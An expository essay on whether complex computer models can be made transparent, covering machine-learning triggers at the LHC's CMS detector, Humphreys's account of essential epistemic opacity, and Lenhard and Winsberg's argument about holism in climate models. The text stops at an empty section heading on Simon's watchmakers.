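# Can Complex Computer Models Be Made Transparent? Humphreys, Lenhard and Winsberg, and Their Critics

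## What it means for a computer model to be opaque

Philosophers of science call a computer model opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Paul Humphreys made opacity a topic in its own right in the early 2000s, when he wrote about computer simulations, and other philosophers have since extended the idea to machine learning. Scientists now use such models to project the climate, study how galaxies form and decide which measurements to store, often with no independent way to check the answer. Everyone in the debate accepts that the opacity exists, but they disagree about how much of it is permanent and what scientists should still try to find out where it is permanent.

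### Sorting collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

The philosopher Kathleen Creel begins *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) with a case from particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, produces far more proton collisions than anyone can store. At CMS, one of its large detectors, an automatic filter called the level-1 trigger cuts forty million events a second down to a hundred thousand and permanently discards the rest. It has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). A traditional trigger applies rules that a physicist could write on a blackboard, such as keeping an event if the sideways momentum of its particle jets adds up to more than a set amount.

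When Creel wrote, CMS physicists were only considering neural networks for this work. These are programs whose rules come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Her source, *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (Duarte, Han and colleagues, 2018), described the exploration of machine learning on the kind of chip the trigger uses as having "only just begun". *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, have since run in the level-1 trigger, operating throughout 2024 and selecting more than four billion events for storage.

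Both networks score events by how unusual they are. Their designers start from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. They train it on a random sample of collisions, nearly all of them ordinary, so it rebuilds ordinary events well and strange ones badly. The rebuilding error can therefore serve as an anomaly score. According to the *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), AXOL1TL takes in up to 19 roughly measured objects, such as muons and jets, while CICADA takes in the energy deposits in one part of the detector as an image of 18 by 14 pixels. In the latest version of AXOL1TL, the score is just Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², the sum of the squared differences between the input numbers and their rebuilt values.

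In one sense, everybody at CMS can say why the trigger kept an event. Its score passed the threshold, and anyone with the weights can recompute that score. But they cannot tell the physical reason from the score, because a high score might come from a new particle, a rare but familiar process or a faulty piece of the detector. Genovese, Ploner and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC*, describe this as a drawback of giving up hand-made variables, whose physical meaning is clear from the start.

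The case is milder than Creel makes it sound, though. She describes networks that would discard events, and physicists who call the prospect "a nightmare". Giacalone (2026) explains in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the CMS networks supplement the ordinary triggers and do not replace them. By Vami's account, the events that only the networks caught make up less than one percent of what the level-1 trigger passes on. Such a network can waste storage, or miss an interesting event that the other triggers also missed, but it does not discard events that they keep. The word "nightmare" comes from Cécile Germain, a computer scientist, who uses it to describe how physicists feel in a 2015 Scientific American news report, *Artificial Intelligence Called In to Tackle LHC Data Deluge*.

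Creel also quotes a remark from Roxlo and Reece's *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) that such a classifier would give little insight into new physics. The remark concerns an imaginary network that tells real collisions from simulated ones, not the trigger, but the worry behind it applies well enough to the trigger too. If the imaginary network flagged some real events as unlike anything in the simulation, the researcher would have little idea why and could not rule out a fault in the simulation software.

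Physicists can recover some of the missing reasons afterwards. Vami describes a test at CMS in which researchers ran an anomaly search on recorded data without giving it a description of top quarks. They then scrambled one input variable at a time to see which ones changed the anomaly score most. Three stood out, and the flagged events had a jet mass of about 173 GeV, a bottom quark and three prongs, which showed that they were top quarks. Genovese and colleagues found a mismatch in simulated data. For one hypothetical particle, the number of electrons and muons best distinguished the flagged events from their neighbours, but the anomaly score followed a different variable more closely. A good physical description of what a network selected can therefore differ from a description of what the network was responding to.

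### How simulations and neural networks work

The philosophical argument began with simulations, and they are opaque for different reasons. In the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives, a computer simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Take a model that states how fast some quantity x changes, dx/dt = f(x). For many models of interest no one can solve such equations with pen and paper. The program therefore replaces continuous time with short steps and computes, in the simplest scheme,

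x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · f(x(t)),

then feeds the result back in to get the next state, and so on. The outcome approximates the solution of the original equation and does not equal it.

A general circulation model, the kind climate scientists use for the global atmosphere and ocean, also divides space into grid boxes and calculates the flow of mass and energy between them from the laws of physics. Clouds and small eddies are smaller than a box, so the grid cannot represent them. Modellers represent them with a parameterization instead, a simplified sub-model of the small process. The encyclopedia's example is cloud cover. Average humidity over a box of 100 square kilometres does not determine how cloudy the box is, but cloudiness tends to rise with humidity, so a modeller can link the two with an adjustable number. Present-day cloud schemes are more elaborate but work on the same idea.

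Physics alone does not determine the values of many of these adjustable parameters, so modellers set them partly by tuning. They run the whole model, compare its output with selected observations, such as the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat, and adjust the parameters until the match is good enough. In *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) write that a general circulation model has several million lines of code. People wrote those lines and could explain most of them one by one, but it is hard to understand how the lines act together over a long run.

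Neural networks become opaque at an earlier stage, because nobody wrote the part that determines what they do. A network is built from units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the perceptron, the ancestor of present networks, a unit returns 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes the logical operation AND. It is easy to see why, since the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. Modern networks arrange such units in layers, with smoother functions in place of the threshold, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next.

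Training sets the weights. The designers choose a loss, a number L that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and start from random weights. The computer then works out, for each weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. This is gradient descent, and the computer repeats it many thousands of times. What comes out is a particular setting of all the weights, and with it a particular function from inputs to outputs, the learned function. Creel points out that a machine-learning system thus involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. Engineers understand the learning procedure well. It fits in one line above. Opacity concerns the function that it leaves behind.

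Roxlo and Reece studied a network that is tiny by current standards. They trained it to tell a hypothetical particle, the stop, from the ordinary top quark. The network takes in nineteen numbers describing a collision, passes them through eleven layers, the widest with 128 units and the narrowest with two, and produces a single number. Its roughly 13,700 weights would fit in a short booklet, but someone who read them would learn almost nothing about what the network was doing. Roxlo and Reece had to develop special techniques to find that out. They found that some units tracked a variable that physicists had designed by hand for the same task, though the network often picked out similar events in subtly different ways.

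### Opacity that remains for experts

People also call models opaque for quite different reasons. A company may sell courts a program that scores defendants but keep the formula secret. A judge or legislature could end that secrecy by ordering the company to publish the formula. In other cases the information is available but the user lacks the training to understand it, as often happens when scientists from different disciplines work together or use off-the-shelf software. Taking a course or asking a colleague to explain the model would help.

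Creel and the other participants in this debate set both situations aside and discuss the opacity that remains when skilled people have full access to the system. The physicists at CMS designed their networks, have every weight and can rerun any event, but they still cannot explain the score in their own terms. Climate scientists are in a similar position when they can read every module of their model but cannot tell which one makes the simulated Arctic too warm. For the machine-learning case, Creel adopts Jenna Burrell's explanation that there is a mismatch between optimization over very many dimensions and the way people reason, a mismatch that neither disclosure nor training removes.

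### Three senses of "ineliminable"

Creel writes that complex computation will always keep some "ineliminable" opacity, and the philosophers she answers say similar things. "Ineliminable" can express three claims of very different strength, and much of the dispute depends on which one an argument supports.

In the strongest sense, a model is opaque if no reasoner, however clever or long-lived, could understand it. The theory of computation has impossibility results this strong. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Creel mentions this in a footnote as one limit on predicting what a system will do. But Turing's proof applies to methods that must work for all programs, and it leaves open whether somebody can understand a particular program. Some computations are also irreducible, which means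 that the only way to get the answer is to go through the steps, but a reasoner with unlimited time could do that.

A weaker claim is that humans cannot remove the opacity, given their lifespan, memory and speed. Someone who checked one step of a calculation every second, without sleep, for eighty years would get through about two and a half billion steps. A laptop does that many in about a second. Creel likewise points out that someone checking a printout of a long computation by hand might understand each line but would not live long enough to finish. These limits depend on who is reading, so it matters whether "human" means an unaided person or a person with other computers to help.

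The weakest claim is that transparency is possible, but only by giving up more money, time or performance than it is worth. A research centre could rewrite its climate model from scratch with every part cleanly separated, but few would fund that. At the collider, *Nanosecond anomaly detection with decision trees and real-time application* (2023) proposes an anomaly detector built from decision trees, whose branching rules a person can inspect. If such a detector performed as well as the networks, the CMS trigger would be opaque only in this weakest sense. Better tools can make a claim of this sort false within a few years.

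If a task is impossible for any reasoner, it is impossible for humans, and if it is impossible for humans, no amount of time or money will let them do it. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a team that spends ten years failing to find the source of an error in its model has learned something about how much work the search takes, but perhaps nothing about the limits of the human mind.

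### Who holds what

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys holds that some computations are opaque to humans because of the kind of beings we are. He had already concluded in his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, that computational science must stop insisting on transparency in such cases. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg hold that the parts of a global climate model depend on one another so heavily that scientists cannot work out how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures. Creel grants that full transparency is often unattainable, but answers that there are several kinds of transparency and that researchers can improve any one of them without having the others.

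Lenhard and Winsberg's claim shows why the three senses are worth keeping apart. In the abstract of their 2010 paper, *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, they call this understanding of a climate model "either extremely difficult or even impossible". "Extremely difficult" could refer to the effort required, but "impossible" could not.

In her conclusion, Creel writes of a "pessimism about transparency" among philosophers interested in modelling. This is her description of Humphreys, Lenhard and Winsberg, who did not call themselves pessimists about transparency. Lenhard and Winsberg called their own position "convergence skepticism", the belief that climate science will continue to have many models with different forecasts.

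## Humphreys on computations too long for a human to check

A physicist who solves an equation on paper can show a colleague every line of the working. With a simulation, she can show the equations, the program and the answer, but not the billions of small calculations in between. In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared such computing with scientific instruments, since instruments extend what people can observe and computers extend what they can model mathematically. But he called many simulations opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) examines this passage as the pioneering account.

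### The two definitions

Five years later Humphreys gave two definitions of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Both definitions apply to processes, which happen on a particular occasion. Humphreys holds that code becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes that equations, algorithms and theorems are not opaque in themselves. A scientist may understand every equation in a climate model and still find the process opaque when the model runs.

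Opacity is relative to the agent X, so the same calculation may be opaque to a student and clear to her teacher. But Humphreys often leaves the agent out when he writes about simulations in general. Beisbart suggests that X is then a human being, or a scientist of average ability.

The time t matters in the first definition because people learn. San Pedro points out that opacity in this sense depends on what X knows, and X can learn until nothing relevant is missing, so a process that is opaque to X in March may be transparent to X in June. The second definition, of essential opacity, has no t and depends instead on what X is capable of, which San Pedro takes to be fixed. He thinks that even essential opacity comes in degrees, but that X's capacities set a limit below which it cannot fall.

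Humphreys says only that the "epistemically relevant elements" of a process depend on what kind of process it is. His example is a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step to accept the theorem and another finds the same step so trivial that she would leave it out.

The phrase "given the nature of X" is harder to interpret. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, go through the possible readings. If "impossible" means logically impossible, hardly any process meets the definition, because a human could check a trillion additions without contradiction. If it means incompatible with X's essence, someone first has to say what the human essence is, and philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle. If it means physically impossible, the answer depends on which physical theory one assumes. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, on which people have finite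 time, space and mental powers, and a process is essentially opaque to them if they cannot justify its relevant elements within those limits. This leaves open whether some longer-lived reasoner could follow the process.

That modest reading fits Humphreys, who wants philosophers of science to ask what people can do in practice. The philosopher Manfred Stöckler had written that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. Humphreys calls this sort of remark a fantasy. He points out that a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for prediction, whatever it could deliver in principle.

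### The argument for essential opacity

Humphreys wrote his 2009 paper in reply to two sceptics. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. In their view, whether a computer gets close enough to the true solution of an equation is a purely mathematical question, and whether the equation fits the world is a question that arises for any model. Humphreys answered that something did change in the 1940s, when scientists first automated the work that leads from a theory to its applications and so put parts of it out of human reach. His argument runs roughly like this:

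1. A simulation reaches its output through a long series of computational steps, and a mistake in any of them could make the output wrong.
2. To know the process fully, somebody would have to examine and justify every step.
3. No person or group could examine so many steps, and there is no shorter way to the same output.
4. The process is therefore essentially opaque to human beings.

The point about a shorter way is easy to overlook. Suppose a quantity grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = kx. A program that moves forward in steps of length Δt multiplies x by (1 + kΔt) at each one, and after n steps it has reached

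xₙ = x₀(1 + kΔt)ⁿ.

Anyone with a pocket calculator can use this formula to compute the millionth value without computing the 999,999 before it, so the number of steps doesn't prevent a person from checking the result.

Computationally irreducible processes have no such shortcut to the exact outcome. In his 2004 discussion of opacity, Humphreys described them as cases where many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". But irreducibility alone does not make a process opaque, since an irreducible process of ten steps is easy to follow. Creel quotes another passage from the book in which Humphreys imagines slowing an irreducible computation down until a human could examine each step, and says that it would then become transparent. For essential opacity, Humphreys needs a process that has no shortcut, or at least no known one, and is far too long for a human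 to check.

Often scientists know only that nobody has found a shortcut. Frigg and Reiss discuss the double pendulum, a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. A formula gives the motion when the hinge is locked, but people have to calculate it numerically when the hinge is free. Frigg and Reiss think that if a mathematician discovered new functions next year that solved the free case too, the model would still relate to the world in the same way. Humphreys replies that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

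In this reply he concedes, seemingly without noticing, that opacity that looks essential can depend on the state of mathematics. The discovery would not change human nature or the number of numerical steps, but nobody would need to check those steps any more. Real irreducibility would be harder to overcome, but Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that even this rules out prediction only if we hold it to the most demanding standards. A scientist who accepts a rougher answer may not need to run the whole process.

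Humphreys illustrates his case with agent-based simulations, programs in which many individuals each follow simple rules. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households on a grid move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Sharply divided districts can form even if each household would accept a fairly mixed one, and none of the rules is about districts. Humphreys says that such large-scale patterns appear only when somebody runs the simulation, and that scientists then need new terms to describe them. He also says that people cannot follow in detail how the program produced them. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would leave "a mountain of computer tape" and asks how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in it.

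Humphreys mentions in a footnote that the first versions of Schelling's model were small enough to work through by hand. Evidently a pattern can surprise a modeller who can check every step, so surprise at the pattern is a separate problem from being unable to check the steps. Most agent-based simulations today have both problems.

Humphreys calls the wider situation the "anthropocentric predicament". Philosophers from Locke onwards mostly studied knowledge as something that people acquire and use. If computers are now better authorities than people on some questions, people have to find a way to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. Humphreys distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which machines do at least part of the science and people still deal with it, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it and human cognitive limits would no longer matter. He finds the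 automated scenario more interesting, but confines his argument to the hybrid one because he expected science to remain there in the near term.

### The arithmetic of checking

The largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. In one hour, such a machine performs

10¹⁸ × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations.

A person who checked one operation per second would need about 10¹⁴ years, some eight thousand times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work, each would have

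3.6 × 10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 4.5 × 10¹¹ operations

to check, which takes about 14,000 years without sleep. The exact speed of checking hardly matters. People who were a hundred times faster would still need more than a century for one hour of computing.

The assumption that every operation needs a check does matter. If only one in a million were relevant, eight billion people could finish in about five days, though a team of a hundred would still need over a million years. If only one in a trillion were relevant, the team of a hundred could finish in a little more than a year. The argument therefore depends on which operations count as "epistemically relevant".

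### Large steps, small steps and the four-colour theorem

Beisbart questions this phrase. A computation has no natural division into steps, and he thinks Humphreys has a problem whichever division he picks. Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. A simulation of 400 years in half-hour steps has about seven million time steps. If those are the elements, they are clearly relevant, but it is not so hard to know something about them. The program can save the simulation's state after each step, and a person who looked at one state per second would see them all in under three months. If the elements are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful whether each is relevant. Either way, the simulation does not count as opaque.

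Humphreys's own comparisons make the second half of the dilemma worse for him. He mentions mathematicians who skip trivial steps, and he treats it as an open question whether the user of an instrument must know what goes on inside it. He also cannot say that relevance depends on what the investigator cares about, because, as Beisbart points out, a simulation would then not be opaque to anyone uninterested in how it worked.

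Durán and Formanek offer a way out of the dilemma, although they wrote before Beisbart stated it. They treat the computation as a justification, an argument from the model and its starting conditions to the result, and they take the relevant elements to be the steps of that argument. A process is opaque to X if X does not have access to all of the steps and cannot survey them. X lacks access if, for example, the machine produces and discards numbers too fast for X to keep up. Surveying the steps means checking each one against a set of rules, which X may be unable to do even with a complete record.

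What counts as one step depends on what X already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits, may take its output as given. According to Durán and Formanek, a person who knew all the basic circuits of a computer could justify every step of a program that only prints "hello world", so the program's execution would not be opaque to her.

Beisbart agrees that this avoids the dilemma. Reading off the simulated climate at noon on some day is easy, but somebody has to redo the arithmetic to check that it follows from the state at half past eleven. Grouping small steps into large ones shortens the list without changing the amount of checking.

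Durán and Formanek took the idea of surveying from a dispute about a mathematical proof. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand configurations, and they used a computer to show that each configuration is "reducible", meaning that no such smallest map can contain it. As Beisbart recounts, Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof was not surveyable, because mathematicians could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations and simply used a computer to do so.

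The comparison is useful, but simulations are harder to check in one respect. A mathematician who doubts the proof can test one configuration without the rest. In a simulation, each time step starts from the result of the one before, so a late step may be calculated correctly and still give a wrong result because of an early mistake.

### Help from other people and from software

Teller's reply raises the question of whether X may have help from others. Scientists already share work that none of them fully understands alone. Humphreys considers this parallel but says that the sources of opacity in computing are "very different", and the figure of 14,000 years supports him for the largest runs. For smaller calculations, whether the parallel holds depends on how the work is organized.

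Eric Schliesser, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, contrasts two historical cases. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of large mathematical tables among many human computers. Each needed to understand only her own step, but a leading mathematician could in principle check the whole. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. The second case comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that even a day-labourer's ordinary belongings depend on so many workers that their number "exceeds all computation". Nobody oversees all of these workers. Dividing up the work reduces opacity only if somebody can still see how the pieces fit together.

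In a later essay, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) treats a process as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time. This is stricter than Humphreys's definition. A flood forecast might be opaque in this sense to an official who has to act tonight, even if a team of experts could trace it within a month. Schliesser also argues that organizations that manage this kind of ignorance create more of it. Governments employ specialists and auditors because no ruler can follow everything, but their work is then hard for anyone else to follow. He expects language models to make this worse, because they replace steps that people could survey.

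A commenter, Kenny Easwaran, suggested that much of the opacity in relying on a language model is like that in relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. That seems right as far as following the steps goes, but Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that scientists can place the trust they depend on only in agents who can take responsibility for what they do. A colleague who has checked her share of a calculation can vouch for it and answer for her mistakes. Because a processor can't do this, spreading a computation over more processors does not provide the kind of assurance that spreading it over colleagues does.

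Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering and that a well-built modular program is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides things deliberately. A programmer uses a ready-made routine so that she need not think about how the machine carries it out. Newman is probably right that modules make faults easier to find and correct. But a well-built program that runs for an hour on the same supercomputer still performs 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, so his remedy does not address the number of steps.

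Somebody could also write a second program to check the first. The human and the checking program together might then count as X, much as Teller counted Appel, Haken and their computer together. Beisbart mentions but leaves open the idea that people coupled with machines may now be the relevant knowers. Humphreys's definitions do not exclude such an X. In his hybrid scenario, however, a human still has to decide whether to believe the checker. It helps if the checker is short enough to read, since she can then study a few pages of code instead of a vast computation. But she still cannot survey the checker's run, which is as far beyond her as the original. Durán and Formanek therefore give up on surveying and argue that a simulation's reliability can justify its results, a view they call computational reliabilism.

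### What a complete check would leave out

Creel makes a different objection, that Humphreys misdescribes the obstacle when he calls computations too fast for humans to follow. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs. Nobody in the debate asks for transparency in real time. Creel allows that Humphreys might agree, given what he says about slowing a computation down. The obstacle to checking a computation is the number of steps. Speed still matters indirectly, because it lets a machine get through 10²¹ steps in an hour.

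Creel's more serious objection is that somebody could trace a computation and still not understand the program. Tracing shows how one input led to one output. Some paths through a program, such as one where it stops at once with an error message, are easy to trace but reveal little about the rest. Nobody can trace every path, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. To predict what the program will do with a new input, or to find the source of unexpected behaviour, a person needs to know how its parts work together, and Creel denies that a collection of traced runs can replace that knowledge.

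Beisbart makes a related point with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation and has checked each calculation. She knows that a variable v exceeded 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may still not see that v exceeded 1 because of these earlier values. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong.

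Susan is also a problem for Durán and Formanek, because by their definition nothing is opaque to her. Beisbart thinks they have only redescribed what modellers call verification, which means showing that a program solves its equations correctly. Modellers know they cannot do this by hand, so they test the program on problems with known solutions. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. HadCM3, for instance, predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood why could say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have produced a rise of 0.32 metres instead.

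She can try to find out by running the model again with changes, but this is slow. Beisbart cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, rerunning those 110 years would take about seven months. Faster machines shorten the wait, but he expects that even a practiced scientist would usually learn only the direction of a change and not its size.

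Beisbart's definition requires more than Humphreys's 2009 definitions do, and it makes opacity something that people can reduce. Humphreys moved closer to it in later work with Rafael Alvarado, which mentions understanding explicitly. Beisbart's change affects how much the arithmetic can prove, because it gives very good reason to think that people will never check every step of a large simulation by hand, but much weaker reason to think that they will never understand one. Understanding seldom requires every step, and leaving out some details can make a process easier to understand. But if Creel is right, even a person who could do all the checking might not know how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.

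## Lenhard and Winsberg on why the parts of a climate model cannot be judged separately

Someone as patient as Beisbart's Susan could check every calculation in a climate model, find no mistake and still not know why the simulated Arctic is too warm. The model may misrepresent clouds, sea ice or the ocean's transport of heat north. This person would lack what Lenhard and Winsberg call analytic understanding, which is knowledge of how far each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, they argue that a form of confirmation holism is an obstacle to such understanding.

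Confirmation holism is an older idea, usually credited to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. They held that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because every test also relies on assumptions about other things, such as how the instruments work. If an astronomer finds a planet somewhere her theory didn't predict, the theory may be false or the telescope may be faulty. She can usually check the telescope by pointing it at something else. Lenhard and Winsberg think climate modellers often have no such check, and they call this form of holism "particularly vicious".

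The number of computational steps, which mattered so much to Humphreys, matters little here. The problem can arise in a program of only ten steps if its parts affect one another, and it need not arise in one of 10²¹ steps if each part adds a separate amount to the answer. Creel notes that Lenhard and Winsberg ask only where a model's successes and failures come from, not for anyone to trace the whole process. Checking the arithmetic would not answer their question, however many people did it. They blame three features of the way scientists build these models, which they call fuzzy modularity, kludging and generative entrenchment.

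### Modules that interact while they run

Programmers divide a large program into modules so that different teams can write, test and repair them separately. A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and the ice, and each contains many parameterizations. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, the model's behaviour comes from "the interaction of the modules—not the interaction of the results of the modules". The atmosphere module passes heat and rain to the ocean module, which passes back a new surface temperature, and each then continues from a state the other has altered. Modellers could inspect the modules one by one if each computed its own result and the program combined the results at the end.

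A calculation shows why the results cannot be added up. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and two modules each add 10 percent of its current value at every step. After ten steps with only one module running, the quantity is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59, a rise of 1.59. With both running, it is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.19, a rise of 5.19, although the two separate rises add up to only 3.19. The two contributions add up exactly within any single step but not over the whole run, because each module also adds 10 percent of what the other has produced.

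O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that Lenhard and Winsberg also use "fuzzy" to describe how parameterizations are developed. Modellers build and test a new parameterization inside a model that already contains others, so they fit it to whatever parts that model happens to have. A cloud scheme that works well in one model may therefore do badly in another, even with its code unchanged.

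### Kludges and the code that grows around them

A kludge is a software fix that makes a program work but has no theoretical basis. Creel compares it to a patch on a tyre. Lenhard and Winsberg stress that programmers choose a kludge because it improves the whole model in its current form, by the measures they currently use. It may be a poor choice once the model or the measures change.

Scientists rarely publish their kludges, so examples are hard to find. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, describes one from a laboratory he visited, where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a tall steel vessel used in chemical processing. Their simulation included a commercial software package that people in the field knew was badly written. The engineers could not see or repair its code, so they changed their own code to work around it until the simulation behaved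 as expected in known cases. Lenhard expects the same from meteorologists who add a hurricane module to a ready-made model of the atmosphere. They seldom know exactly how the original modellers tuned it, so they build corrections for its odd behaviour into their own module.

The philosopher William Wimsatt uses the term "generative entrenchment" for the way later parts of a system come to depend on earlier ones. Suppose an early ocean module loses slightly too much heat, and a programmer adds a correction to the atmosphere to compensate. Ten years later, other people have adjusted the sea ice and the clouds with that correction in place. Removing it would now disrupt both, so the modellers keep it and fit the next part around it. As Lenhard says, the only explanation for a piece of code may then be its history.

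Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames the holism, like opacity in general, on poor software practice. He cites research on a large software system that had gone through many releases. Faults that involved more than one component took over twenty times as many changes to correct as faults in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. Newman takes this as a reason to design programs properly from the start. The same figures also suggest that separating the parts of a poorly designed program later takes a lot of work.

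Lenhard largely agrees that a disciplined team could in principle keep its code clean, but says that deadlines, money and borrowed software work against it in practice. If he is right, kludging and entrenchment make climate models opaque only in the weakest of the senses distinguished earlier, where removing the opacity would take more time and money than anyone will spend. Fuzzy modularity is harder to avoid. The atmosphere and ocean constantly affect each other, so their modules must interact constantly too, even in a perfectly written model.

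### Dividing up an error of 5 °C

In an invented example, modellers have a model with no error in its average temperature and want to add two sub-models, A and B. They run the model with neither, with A alone, with B alone, and with both.

| New sub-models in use | Error of the whole model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 °C |
| A only | 1 °C |
| B only | 1 °C |
| A and B | 5 °C |

If they add A first, the error rises from 0 to 1 °C, and adding B then raises it to 5 °C, so A seems to account for 1 °C and B for 4 °C. If they add B first, the figures are reversed. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed as a "first law of climate modeling" that anyone trying to understand cause and effect should change no more than one thing at a time. O'Loughlin quotes this rule with approval. It is good advice, but two people could follow it here and blame different sub-models.

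They could agree to attribute 2.5 °C to each sub-model. This is the average over the two orders, (1 + 4) ÷ 2, and economists use the same averaging rule, the Shapley value, to divide the proceeds of joint work. But the modellers could just as well attribute 1 °C to A, 1 °C to B and the remaining 3 °C to the pair. Both divisions fit all four runs, and the choice between them is a convention.

The modellers in this example are not missing any information. No reasoner could work out each sub-model's true share of the blame, even with further runs, because there are no true shares. This also makes the impossibility less worrying, since the modellers know that taking out either sub-model removes 4 of the 5 degrees, which is most of what they need to repair the model. O'Loughlin sees a related difficulty for Lenhard and Winsberg. If they would reject every diagnosis that does not establish whether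 a sub-model is 100 percent or 50 percent to blame, they have ruled out success in advance and have no need to look at evidence. Since they do look at evidence, he concludes that they must mean something less strict.

In a real model the modellers would not have the complete table. Twenty sub-models that can each be in or out give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The low-resolution HadCM3 takes about two days of processor time to simulate a year, so at that speed one processor would need some 5,700 years to simulate a single year for every combination. More processors would shorten the wait, but switching parts off is itself a problem. A model without any clouds has a climate so unlike the Earth's that its errors mean little. Modellers therefore have to replace the cloud scheme with a simpler one, and the answer then depends on the replacement.

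Modelers could skip most of the combinations of sub-models if they knew that most sub-models hardly affect one another. This depends on the particular model, and the argument from fuzzy modularity does not show how often it is true.

### Errors that cancel

Now take a different model, in which two sub-models, C and D, do not affect each other at all. C makes the planet 2 °C too cold and D makes it 2 °C too warm, so the error of the whole is

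−2 + 2 = 0,

and the model matches the observed temperature perfectly. Then a research group replaces C with a flawless version. The model is suddenly 2 °C too warm, and anyone who judges by overall performance will conclude that the new version is worse. The group might go back to the old C, or it might keep the new one and adjust something else until the extra 2 °C disappears. The adjustment would be a kludge, and it would hide the fault in D even better.

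Unlike in the example with A and B, each sub-model here has an error of a definite size. The modellers cannot find it because they learn from their test only that the two errors add up to zero, which would also be true if both were zero, or if they were −7 and +7. Climate scientists call this kind of success a "balance of approximations". Lenhard cites Mauritsen and colleagues, who pointed out in a 2012 paper on tuning a global model that adjusting parameters to suit overall behaviour makes errors, gaps and bugs compensate for one another.

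These errors may not always cancel. If the error in D grows to +3 °C in a warmer climate while the error in C stays the same, a model that matched the present exactly will be 1 °C wrong about the future.

More observations can help. Suppose the error in C counts double in winter. The winter temperature will be off by 2 × (−2) + 2 = −2 °C, and the modellers can work out both errors from the two results. But to do this they must already know how one sub-model affects the whole, namely that the error in C counts double in winter. This is harder to find out where sub-models also interact, as A and B do.

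### Simon's watchmakers

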